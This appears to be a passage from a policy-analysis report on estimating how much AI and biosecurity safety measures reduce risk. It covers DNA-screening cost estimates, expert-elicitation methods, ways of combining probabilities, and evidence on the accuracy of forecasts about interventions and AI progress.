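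The rule's benefits could fall below its cost if several inputs are wrong at once. If the true chance of a pandemic is 0.4%, and both the chance that it starts with an EU order and the number of events the policy prevents are half what RAND assumes, the benefits fall by 90%, to about €410 million a year. That is less than the cost of €660 million. Any one of these three errors alone would leave the benefits above the cost.

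RAND may overestimate the benefits of each policy because it compares the policy with current practice, and screening may spread without a new law. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. If suppliers now screen half of all orders and would reach 70% anyway, a rule that brings them to 90% adds 20 percentage points of coverage, not the 40 found by comparing with current practice. Many pollution forecasts were too high for the same reason.

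The cost estimate could be too high as well. RAND assumes that checking the customer behind each flagged order costs €100, but notes that some companies now do it for about $20. This looks like the common mistake of not allowing for technology to get cheaper. If benefits and costs are both overestimated, their ratio might still be about right.

The three authors who set the 80% goal work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that promotes DNA screening and commissioned RAND's study. RAND says that its funders do not determine its conclusions, and it offers the full spreadsheet on request, so a sceptic can change any input. This access matters more here than for an ordinary pollution rule, because pandemics are too rare to check the forecast by counting them.

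Other parts of the forecast can be checked. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan a later evaluation when they adopt a rule, including which outcomes to measure and what data they will need. For DNA screening, the EU could record how many orders suppliers screen before and after the rule begins, and track the cost of each check and the number of legitimate orders that suppliers reject. It could also send suppliers realistic test orders to see how many dangerous sequences they catch. After a few years, these measurements could replace many of RAND's assumptions about compliance, costs and how well screening works, but the estimated chance of a pandemic would still depend largely on expert judgement.

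## Asking experts for probabilities with and without the measure

Most estimates of what an AI safety measure would achieve rely at some point on someone's judgement. RAND's model of DNA screening, for example, took its chance of a pandemic from a survey of experts. To learn how much a measure lowers a risk, researchers need to ask each expert for the probability of the harm both with the measure and without it.

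### Why ratings are not enough

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asking 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk from AI. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing, depending on the risk. Of the experts, 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only 51% agreed that it would be effective against damage to democracy.

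These percentages show how many experts think a measure helps, not how much they think it helps. Suppose every expert thinks a reporting rule would cut a risk by 2%, while half think a licensing scheme would cut it by 60% and half think it would do nothing. Reporting gets 100% agreement and licensing gets 50%, but on average the experts expect licensing to cut the risk by 30%, fifteen times as much as reporting.

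Uuk and colleagues also note as a limitation that their survey assumed the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. The answers therefore come closer to estimating efficacy than effectiveness. A survey like this is still a practical way to draw up a shortlist, since a busy panel could not be expected to give careful probabilities for 27 measures and four risks.

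### From choosing the experts to asking them again

Experts are hard to choose because few people know enough about both AI and the harm in question. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates need both kinds of knowledge. One way to deal with the shortage is to ask different experts about different parts of the question. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes a medical study in which geneticists estimated the accuracy of a genetic test while cardiologists estimated how the disease would progress. For a DNA-screening law, suppliers could estimate how many orders the law would cover, and people who study terrorism could estimate how attackers would respond.

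Superforecasters are also worth including. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they were about as accurate as domain experts overall. The workshop participants doubted that this would hold for highly technical questions, such as how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. A panel with both groups lets researchers see whether they disagree.

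Every expert should then get the same evidence file, with the definition of the harm, past incidents, any tests of the measure and the record of similar measures elsewhere. *Using Expert Elicitation to Adjust Published Intervention Effects* describes how health economists prepared such a file for clinicians who had to judge whether a published result would hold in their own health service. The file covered the quality of local care, the complexity of local patients' conditions and possible biases in the original research. The clinicians then adjusted the published effect. A similar file on an AI filter could start with the filter's test result, then describe which models lack the filter, who the likely attackers are and how the test differed from real attacks.

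Researchers should test the wording of their questions and give the experts some practice before collecting answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked panels of experts simulated by AI models how AI would change the ransom that criminals collect. The information sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average of $550,000 from those who do. The panels gave answers below the level without AI, apparently because they confused the amount per payment with the average across all victims, which is $165,000. The problem disappeared when the question specified which amount was meant. Human experts could easily make the same mistake, so testing a draft questionnaire on an AI model first is a quick precaution.

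Practice in giving probabilities matters most for rare events. An expert who types 0.3 might mean 0.3% or 30%, and one such mistake can distort the average badly. Showing experts each answer as a frequency ("three times in 1,000 years") helps them catch the mistake.

Each expert first answers privately, with written reasons, so that a confident or senior colleague can't determine everyone else's estimate. The researchers then share the answers and reasons without names, the experts discuss them, and everyone answers privately again. The second round lets the experts correct misreadings and use facts that only some of them knew at first.

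Estimates usually get closer together in the second round, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about the risk of an epidemic, then surveyed 65 of them again after showing them the results of a relevant laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. In the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the answers to questions about possible future trials fell into a much narrower range. Because the forecasters saw the trial results and the other forecasts together, the survey can't show how much of the narrowing came from new evidence and how much from following the group.

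### Four protocols

*The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, describes three leading ways to organise these steps: Delphi, the Sheffield method and Cooke's method. The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used for its models of cyberattacks, is a fourth.

| Protocol | What the experts do | How the answers become one estimate |
|---|---|---|
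| Delphi | Answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary after each | Researchers combine the final answers |
| Sheffield method | Answer alone, then meet with a facilitator | The group agrees on one answer and a range |
| IDEA | Answer alone, discuss, then answer alone again | Researchers combine the second answers |
| Cooke's method | Answer alone, including test questions | Researchers give more weight to those who did well on the test |

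Delphi suits large or scattered panels, such as the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed, because the experts don't have to meet. Anonymity also makes it easier for them to change their minds. But a written summary conveys less than a conversation, and people may move towards the average without learning anything. The rule for when to stop also needs care if the harm is rare. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) ran a Delphi with 50 copies of an AI model and stopped once the standard deviation of the estimates was below 10%. If that means percentage points, the rule is sensible for an event with a probability near 50%. But a panel whose estimates of a rare catastrophe ran from 0.01% to 5% would meet it in the first round, despite disagreeing by a factor of 500.

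The Sheffield method gives a facilitator time to find out why experts disagree, and it gives the decision-maker one answer with an agreed explanation. The facilitator usually asks the experts what a rational outsider would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up their own view. The method needs a skilled facilitator to stop forceful people from dominating, and a single answer can hide a disagreement that the decision-maker should know about.

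Experts using IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") talk with each other but don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Murray and colleagues adopted this format because earlier research suggests that it reduces overconfidence. Researchers can then adjust each range to a common level of confidence. If an expert's best guess is 3% and they are 60% sure that the truth is between 2% and 6%, multiplying the distances from the best guess by 90/60 gives a 90% range of 1.5% to 7.5%.

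That calculation can produce negative probabilities for rare harms. If an expert's best guess is 0.3% and they are 50% sure the true value is between 0.05% and 1%, the stretched range would have a lower limit of −0.15%. Stretching the range by ratios instead of differences avoids this. The researchers also have to explain what kind of range they want. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the range expresses the expert's uncertainty about a factor's value, not how much that value varies from one attack to the next.

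Murray and colleagues shortened their questionnaire by leaving out steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI. This makes sense for a study of uplift, since AI can't raise those success rates by much. A study of a safety measure should keep those steps, because a measure could reduce a high success rate more than a low one.

Cooke's method starts from the idea that experts should earn their influence. Along with the real questions, they answer test questions to which only the researchers know the answers, giving a range each time. An expert's calibration score measures how well those ranges match the truth. If someone gives 90% ranges, for example, about nine in ten should contain the right answer. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is then:

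weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff

The researchers rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison of 45 studies in which Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44. However, the comparison used the scoring formula from Cooke's own method, and the same test questions both set the weights and judged the result. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Cooke's weights would do better on other questions.

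A short test also measures calibration poorly. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of giving ranges that contain it on at least nine of ten questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Related questions make this worse, since an expert who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. Under the standard formula for clustered data, ten questions whose results have a correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this correlation.

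Weighting is most useful when some panel members are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on panels of AI models. Equal weights did well when all the models were strong, but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. For a panel on AI safety measures, good test questions might be about trials of earlier safeguards whose results are not yet public. Questions about general AI facts would be easier to write, but someone can know a lot about AI and still misjudge how well a safeguard works.

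No elicitation method is clearly best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical support for almost any choice of method. IDEA is a reasonable default for a panel of ten or twenty people, because it combines discussion with private answers and doesn't depend on good test questions.

Using AI models in place of human experts, as SaferAI did, costs far less. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because AI models are estimating the risks of AI, and expect policymakers to trust such estimates less. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than human forecasters did. If newer models do the same, they will overestimate the risk of rare harms.

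### Two probabilities or one reduction

Researchers can ask experts for the risk with and without the measure and subtract, or ask directly how much the measure would lower the risk. *Reference Case Methods* recommends asking about things that experts might observe. A doctor sees how many patients recover on a treatment but never sees its relative effect, so some of the studies in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation* asked for probabilities instead. Asking for two probabilities also requires the expert to state the baseline risk, which a relative reduction leaves out.

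Experts may know more about the reduction than about the risk. Someone who doesn't know whether the risk of an attack is 0.1% or 5% might still have good reason to think that a filter would stop a third of attackers. Rounding can also hide the reduction, because an expert who thinks a measure would lower the risk from 1.2% to 0.8% might write 1% twice. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) shows that asking directly about a change can work. Its experts privately gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the price change for each type of food under each scenario, and the researchers combined the answers using Cooke's weights. A sensible compromise is to ask for the percentage reduction and the risk without the measure, then show the expert the implied risk with the measure and let them change any of the three.

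Asking for both probabilities on the same page creates a different problem. Experts who see two boxes may assume the numbers should differ, and so enter a slightly lower probability for the case with the measure even if they think it is useless.

A researcher could avoid this by asking half the panel for the risk without the measure and the other half for the risk with it. But forecasters disagree so much about rare risks that the comparison would need a very large panel. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the logarithms of the estimates followed a bell curve with this spread, a study would need about 500 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a measure that halves the risk.

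It is more practical to ask every expert for both probabilities and measure the bias. The questionnaire could include a dummy measure that should have no effect, such as moving a regulator to a different building. If experts report an average reduction of 5% for the dummy, then a reduction of 8% for a real measure is only weak evidence that the measure works. The instructions should also state that "no change" and "the risk goes up" are acceptable answers.

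### Checking the answers against each other

An expert's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 4% if a government rejects a measure and 2% if it adopts it, and thinks adoption is 50% likely. Their overall estimate should then be 3%. If they say 1%, at least one of their answers is wrong, and the researcher can ask them which. The researcher can also check that the expert doesn't rate an epidemic with a million deaths as more likely than one with at least 100,000, and that adding a second useful measure doesn't raise their estimate of the risk.

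In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and AI specialists, five or six of whom answered each question. One harm they considered was an AI agent repeatedly improving the software that lets it act on its own. They estimated the probability of this at 90% without restrictions on how programs can call AI models, and 67% with them. Their estimate was 60% if the United States adopted both these restrictions and a ban on the open release of powerful models, and 90% if it adopted at most one of the two policies. Metaculus concluded that restricting the calls could be a high-impact policy.

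The workshop also forecast a 7% chance of the restrictions and a 5% chance of both policies, which leaves 2% for the restrictions alone. If x is the probability of the harm in that last case, the figures fit together only if:

(5 × 60% + 2 × x) / 7 = 67%

This gives x = 84.5%. The forecasts together imply that the restrictions alone would lower the chance of the harm by only about 5 percentage points, not 23. Most of the apparent benefit comes from cases in which the government adopts both policies. The participants may not have believed this, since medians from such small groups may be inconsistent with each other, but a facilitator who had done the calculation could have asked whether they did.

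Participants in the same workshop put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and at 10% if not. They expected danger to make adoption more likely, which makes forecasts conditioned on "if the government adopts the policy" an unreliable guide to the policy's effect.

Researchers can also compare an expert's overall estimate with the product of the probabilities for each step. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-factor model of one route to an epidemic, an attack by an individual or a very small group. Righetti estimated an annual probability of 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his report then gave their own estimates for the factors and for the whole. Their medians for the two cases were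 0.1% and 0.6%. The match is encouraging, but they had presumably seen his numbers first. Private estimates made before reading the report would have been a stronger check.

### A survey of biological risk and two safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities, which ratings of agreement don't provide. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

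The participants estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They first gave an overall probability, then one for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, including AI that matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

To assess the safeguards, participants had to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and then estimate the risk with two measures in place. One would require the most advanced AI models to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download them, and to have safeguards against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The other would have major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

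| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Overall forecast, with no assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both measures | 0.4% |

With AI that capable, the two measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. The relative reduction is 0.85 / 1.25, or 68%. The capability added 0.95 points to the overall forecast, so the measures remove 0.85 / 0.95, or 89%, of the increase. (Risk also came back close to the overall forecast in the version with 10% of non-experts.)

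The 68% is the safer figure to quote. The 89% depends on 0.3% being the risk without the new capability, but the overall forecast already includes some chance that AI will have that capability by 2028. Screening would also stop some people who don't use AI. If it lowered the risk without the new capability from 0.3% to 0.2%, half of the remaining 0.4% would still come from AI, and the measures would have removed 79% of the AI-related increase instead of 89%.

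The 68% reduction is for both measures together, and each one's share depends on which comes first. For example, either measure alone might lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.7%, and both together to 0.4%. The first measure a government adopts would then lower the risk by 0.55 percentage points, and the second by only another 0.3. A government whose AI companies already have good safeguards should therefore use the smaller figure for screening. A survey of two measures therefore needs four probabilities: with neither, with each alone, and with both.

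The AI measure also combines safeguards against jailbreaks with a rule on proprietary models. The safeguards do little if an attacker can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, so the rule may account for much of the effect by making it harder for attackers to switch to such models. The 68% figure shouldn't be applied to a country that adopts the safeguards but lets companies release similar models openly.

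The design is otherwise good. Holding AI capabilities constant removes one of the main links between the level of danger and adoption of the measure, though experts could still take a screening law as a sign that governments had uncovered a plot.

The absolute reduction is much less certain than a single median suggests. Parry and colleagues asked about a very similar event in 2028 and also got a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of their forecasters put the probability at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If the measures removed 68% of the risk, the absolute reduction would be 0.0034 percentage points starting from 0.005% and 0.68 percentage points starting from 1%.

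RAND took its 1% annual chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 from this survey. But the survey asked about any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed millions. Some of the epidemics the experts had in mind would have been far smaller, so 1% may be too high for the event in RAND's model.

### Medians can mislead

The 68% comes from the difference between two medians, one for the risk without the measures and one for the risk with them. Different experts may have given these medians, which can badly distort the result. Here is an example with three invented experts.

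| | Risk without the measure | Risk with it | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 10% |
| Expert B | 4% | 3.9% | 0.1 points | 2.5% |
| Expert C | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% |
| Median of the column | 4% | 1% | 0.1 points | 10% |

Two of the three experts think the measure does almost nothing, and the median reduction is 0.1 points. The median risk still falls from 4% to 1%, so a report that gave only the median risks would suggest a reduction of 3 points, or 75%, even though no expert expects a reduction close to 3 points.

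Researchers should therefore calculate each person's reduction before summarising. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey used the same approach to estimate how much of the total risk of a global catastrophe comes from AI. It divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes, then took the median of these ratios, which was 67% if AI progress is rapid. Dividing the median risk from AI (10%) by the median risk from all causes (15%) happens to give the same figure, but the two methods can give different results.

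The median reduction can also be a poor guide. If a funder trusts the three experts equally, there is a one-in-three chance that the measure lowers the risk by 9 points, which might easily justify the cost, but the median does not reflect this chance. Publishing each expert's pair of answers anonymously lets readers see how the experts disagree and calculate whatever summary they need.

### Arithmetic or geometric means

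A clear advantage of the arithmetic mean is that the fall in the experts' average risk always equals the average of their individual reductions. The three experts' average risk is 5% without the measure and 1.93% with it. This fall of 3.07 percentage points is also the average of their individual reductions of 0.1, 0.1 and 9 points. However, Expert C accounts for 9 of the 9.2 points that the three reductions add up to.

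Many forecasters prefer a geometric mean, usually of odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. Forecasters multiply the odds from n experts, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. For the three experts, this gives 3.5% without the measure and 1.5% with it, a reduction of 2 percentage points.

The arithmetic and geometric means differ more when experts disagree by large factors, as they do about catastrophes. Suppose two forecasters give the lower and upper quartile estimates from Parry and colleagues, 0.005% and 1%. The arithmetic mean is 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.07%. A measure that halves the risk would lower it by about 0.25 percentage points using the arithmetic mean, seven times the reduction using the geometric mean.

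Supporters of the geometric mean argue that the arithmetic mean gives almost no weight to very low estimates. If one expert says 1%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5% whether the other says one in 10,000 or one in a billion, although the second answer expresses far more confidence that the harm won't happen. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if every expert learns a fact that multiplies their odds by ten, the combined odds also go up exactly tenfold, which isn't true of the arithmetic mean.

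People can't reliably tell tiny probabilities apart, and the geometric mean of experts' estimates depends heavily on them. Suppose two experts say 1% and a third says one in a million. The geometric mean is 0.046%. If the third had said one in 10,000, it would be 0.22%, nearly five times as high. The arithmetic mean is about 0.67% either way. If any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others answer.

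Whether to combine the experts' probabilities with an arithmetic or a geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold rival theories of how attackers behave, and each theory is equally likely to be right, the probability of the harm is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities the theories imply. Murray and colleagues in effect use this mean by picking one expert at random for each simulation run. If the experts share a theory but each has separate evidence or makes random errors that scale the estimate up or down, the geometric mean makes more sense.

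Disagreements about AI catastrophes seem mostly of the first kind, which favours the arithmetic mean for deciding whether a measure is worth its cost. A decision-maker can calculate both means and needs to choose between them only if they lead to different decisions.

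## How accurate judgements of effect have been

An expert who thinks a measure would lower the annual risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 0.15% has made two forecasts, one with the measure and one without it. Nobody can score both, because governments will either adopt the measure or not.

Even the forecast that applies is almost impossible to check. The chance of a century without an epidemic is 74% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 0.15%. A hundred years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.16 to 1, and it would take about 2,000 such years to favour it by 20 to 1.

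Scoring rules can also give the wrong forecast a better score. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In a year without an event, a forecast of 0.3% gets a penalty of 0.000009 and a forecast of zero gets none. If the true annual risk is 0.3%, a forecaster who says zero every year still has a 74% chance of having the better score after 100 years.

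Researchers have instead scored forecasts of things that happen more often or sooner. Randomised trials are especially useful because they show what happens on average both with and without a treatment.

### Novices in a laboratory

The closest case to AI risk is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

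| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |

The forecasts were much further off for the group with AI, in which only four of 77 people finished. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million, and even at the superforecasters' 16% it would have been below 1%. In the group without AI, five of 76 people finished, which isn't very surprising if the true rate was 12%.

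It is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about the proportional effect of AI. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which does not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

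The virologists forecast the success rates least accurately, but their median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate. This may be luck, and a ratio of medians is a crude summary. Still, the match suggests that someone can misjudge how hard a task is and have a reasonable idea of how much a tool helps. For the same reason, estimates of a safety measure's relative effect could be more reliable than estimates of the underlying risk.

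The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. None of Parry and colleagues' comparisons between groups was statistically significant at the usual threshold. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters came out lowest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than 75% of the samples. This is decent evidence, but only about this one trial.

After the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They seem to regard laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate rose only to 0.7%.

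The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with today's models. Many participants struggled to get accurate answers, especially about which DNA fragments and materials to order. Forecasters who had seen the results expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those forecasts would be worth testing, because forecasters have also made the opposite mistake about AI.

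### AI abilities that arrived early

Most participants in the 2025 survey that asked about DNA screening and AI safeguards did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

This early arrival also provides a rough test of the survey's conditional forecasts. The median expert had put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. After AI reached it, the later panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed still gave a median of 0.3% for a very similar event. The panels differed, and some forecasters may not have heard about o3. Still, people may expect a new ability to be far more alarming than they find it once it exists. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate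 both the risk from the ability and the number of percentage points by which a safeguard would reduce that risk.

Forecasts of AI progress in general have been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

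Todd forecast faster AI progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. He attributes the error partly to assuming a rate of progress between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it.

Some forecasts were closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI used to link AI ability to the risk of cyberattacks. Forecasters expected 62%, and models reached 82%. Anyone who used that forecast to plan for cyber risk would have underestimated how capable attackers could soon become.

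Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that people underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and overestimate how soon that improvement has effects outside them. These errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

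Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial but among the least accurate on AI progress. One explanation is that they generally expect less change than other people. This makes their forecasts more accurate when a new tool has less effect than hoped but less accurate when a trend speeds up, so a good record on one kind of question may not mean they will be accurate on the other.

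### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists have a much longer record of predicting what an intervention will do. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported their results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found. But the average forecast for a project predicted the actual effect well, so the forecasts were better for telling strong interventions from weak ones than for estimating the size of their effects.

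Expertise in the relevant field did not make people more accurate, and those who were more confident in their forecasts did worse. This makes it harder to choose a panel, since the obvious candidates are specialists who sound confident.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) draws on five studies in which scientists predicted the results of behavioural experiments. The scientists overestimated how well the interventions would work, and simple statistical models were at least as accurate. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* also found that forecasts about an intervention in a field trial were systematically too optimistic.

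AI models can now forecast treatment effects too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave them the published plans for economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the outcome varies from person to person), compared with 0.082 from predicting the average effect found in the other studies. The models' forecast ranges also contained the result about as often as they should.

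That calibration may not hold in other fields. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested language models' predictions of drug trial results, and the models' 90% ranges contained the result only 58% to 70% of the time. An AI model's forecasts for a safety measure would need their own test before anyone relied on the ranges.

### Effects that shrink at scale

Even a correct forecast of a trial's result can overstate what a policy will achieve. The best evidence on this comes from nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares 26 trials in academic journals with every eligible trial by two American units that run nudges for government agencies. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people.

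| | Journal trials | Government trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Relative increase | 33.5% | 8.1% |

The median forecaster expected the government nudges to add 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual figure. DellaVigna and Linos suspect that forecasters relied on published studies without allowing for unpublished ones. They estimated that, in the journal sample, a trial without a significant result was about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as a trial with one. In the later published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap between the journal and government trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since the government units used more letters and emails and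 less in-person contact.

In a small sample, a weak effect can pass a significance test only if chance exaggerates it. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulated study with a 6% chance of detecting the true effect. The statistically significant results overstated the effect nearly tenfold on average, and about one in four had the wrong sign. An AI company that tries several safeguards on a few customers each, then reports the one that did best, will have the same problem.

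Trials also tend to take place where the intervention is likely to work. *The connection between varying treatment effects* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses evidence that sites that volunteer for trials differ from others in ways that affect the result. For an AI safeguard, the volunteers might be customers with good security teams that respond to every alert, and the safeguard may do much less for customers who ignore alerts.

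Results vary a lot from place to place, even without bias. Wiblin and Harris (2018) describe Vivalt's earlier analysis of 635 papers on programmes in developing countries, in which a typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100%. If past programmes raised test scores by an average of half a standard deviation, the next had only an even chance of raising them by between zero and one standard deviation. One good trial of a safeguard therefore isn't enough to be confident of the same benefit elsewhere.

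### Why the chosen measure tends to disappoint

Regulators' forecasts of benefits can be too high simply because decision-makers pick the option with the best estimate. The same bias arises whenever a funder ranks proposals, and its size is easy to calculate if the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

Suppose ten measures would cut a risk by 15% on average, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The estimates are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The best guess of a measure's true effect is then:

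best guess = average + k × (estimate − average)

where k = 10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31.

The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 43%, but the measure with that estimate will cut the risk by only about 24%. It is still the best choice available. If the funder expects the full 43%, they will overestimate the benefit and might cancel another precaution as a result.

The correction can also change which measure looks best when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose one measure has an estimated effect of 45% with a typical error of 20 points, because the estimate comes from one person's judgement. Another has an estimated effect of 30% with a typical error of 5 points, because several teams have tested it. Using the same average and spread, the best guesses are 21% for the first and 27% for the second. Nobody knows the true average and spread for AI safety measures,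 so the funder would have to borrow rough values from fields such as computer security.

Adjusting for random error doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share. People who propose a measure usually believe in it, and some will gain if it is adopted. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) warns that experts' estimates may reflect both their hopes and a published literature that already overstates effects. Several advocates who have read the same papers can therefore give similar estimates that are all too high.

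In the nudge study, however, practitioners who worked on nudges had a median forecast of 1.95 percentage points, which was about 40% too high but far closer to the true 1.4 than the other forecasters' 4. They presumably wanted nudges to work as much as anyone, but they were probably more accurate because they had seen ordinary results, including failures that never reached a journal. Excluding everyone involved with a measure would lose this knowledge, so it may be better to include them and ask what happened the last few times they tried something similar.

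### What improves the estimates

Averaging several people's forecasts takes little effort and works well. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, experts predicted how hard people would work at an online task under different incentives. The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results across treatments and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

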